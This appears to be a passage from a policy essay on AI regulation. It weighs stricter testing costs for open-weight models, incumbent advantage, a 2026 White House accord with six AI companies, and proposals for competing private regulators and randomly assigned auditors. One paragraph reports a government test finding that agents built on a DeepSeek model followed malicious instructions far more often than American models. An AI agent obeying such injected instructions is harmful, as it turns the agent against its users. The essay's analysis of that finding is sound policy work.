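This can justify a stricter test for open-weight models. Suppose a company would find a flaw in a closed model and withdraw it after 30 days, while people would keep using an open model for two years, about 24 times as long. If harm grows in proportion to time in use, the open model needs a failure rate about 24 times lower to keep the expected damage the same. By the earlier rule for clean trials, testing the closed model to a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, or $60,000 at $20 each. Testing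 the open model to the equivalent limit takes about 73,000 trials, or about $1.5 million.

The stricter test would also help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights of their best models private. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps generic drugs off the market. Its main evidence is his proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests. That power would apply to both open and closed models, but it could restrict open models more, because a regulator has more reason to block a release it can't reverse.

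Other duties could exclude open models without mentioning them. A developer can't monitor what people do with copies on their own computers, so a law that required every developer to watch for misuse would in effect ban publishing weights. Legislators who want to allow open models that pass a strict test have to write separate duties for them.

The argument for restrictions also depends on what else people can download. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and an American law wouldn't stop them. Blocking an American model could prevent a great deal of harm if it would be the first with a dangerous capability, but if a foreign model with the same capability is already available, blocking the American one prevents little harm and sends its users to the foreign model. The US Commerce Department studied the question in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify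 restrictions, but models have become far more capable since.

Sacks, who in July had cited the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an argument against regulation, wrote in August that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", Fortune (2026) reported. This treats publishing a model and selling access to it as the same thing, and Anthropic sells access at very large scale. A person can think a model is too dangerous to publish and still want millions of people to use it. Sacks's remark does identify a real drawback, though, because customers who can only rent a model depend on its owner's prices and rules.

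Official warnings about Chinese models could protect American developers even without a ban. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. A cautious bank might respond by dropping every Chinese model, much as European websites dropped small advertising vendors. This would benefit American companies even if the warning was accurate. The office tested American models the same way, including an open-weight one from OpenAI, so protectionism is a less likely explanation for the result.

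### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has that name because Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

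The vice president presented the accord as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

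Amodei wrote in November that the steps advocated in the accord were similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the accord, because supervisors already work in banks' offices and the White House could have got the idea elsewhere. Meta's decision to sign the accord suggests that Zuckerberg objects less to audits than to a standards body run by Meta's competitors.

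The accord is voluntary and requires nothing of companies that didn't sign it, but it could still affect them. Six very large customers have to hire auditors by the same date from an industry that hardly exists yet, so a smaller developer might have to wait or pay more. The minimum standards could also spread if federal agencies required them of suppliers, or if courts treated them as the ordinary level of care. A start-up would then have to meet standards that suit companies with thousands of employees. Publishing a simpler version for small developers and inviting companies outside the six to comment before January would take little effort and reduce that risk.

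### Competing private regulators

A market in regulation is an alternative to a single industry body. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

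Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this idea also comes partly from an incumbent. But unlike the Standards Authority, it would let an entrant choose another regulator. If one regulator demanded a $6 million test that suited only large companies, another could win smaller companies as clients with a cheaper test that worked as well.

Under the framework for private governance that Dean Ball published in 2025, government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Certification would be voluntary, so it wouldn't be a legal barrier to entry, but the protection would be worth far more to large companies. If the expected cost of such lawsuits is 1 percent of revenue and certification costs $5 million a year, an incumbent with $20 billion in revenue would buy certification to avoid $200 million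 in expected costs. A challenger with $30 million in revenue would expect only $300,000 in costs, so certification wouldn't be worth buying. The incumbent would then spend 0.025 percent of its revenue on certification, while the challenger would face expected lawsuit costs of 1 percent. Fees that rise with revenue would remove most of that difference.

The small number of frontier developers is a problem for both plans. FINRA regulates thousands of firms and could lose any one of them without much harm. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, each would lose half its income when one client left. A regulator that dependent on each client would find it hard to tell one that its new model wasn't safe. Extending the system to hundreds of smaller developers would give the regulators more clients, but only by regulating companies that may not need it.

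The government is supposed to prevent this by checking the private regulators' results. That works for common accidents but not for catastrophes that have never happened, because a lenient regulator and a careful one could both report no disasters for ten years. The government would have to use indirect measures, such as how many known flaws each regulator finds in a test model. Judging regulators this way would require much of the expertise that they were meant to supply.

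A better way to pay auditors might help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work other inspectors checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

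A government could assign and pay AI regulators in the same way, and they would then have little to fear from angering a developer. But developers couldn't switch to a cheaper regulator, so entrants would lose the main advantage the market was meant to give them.
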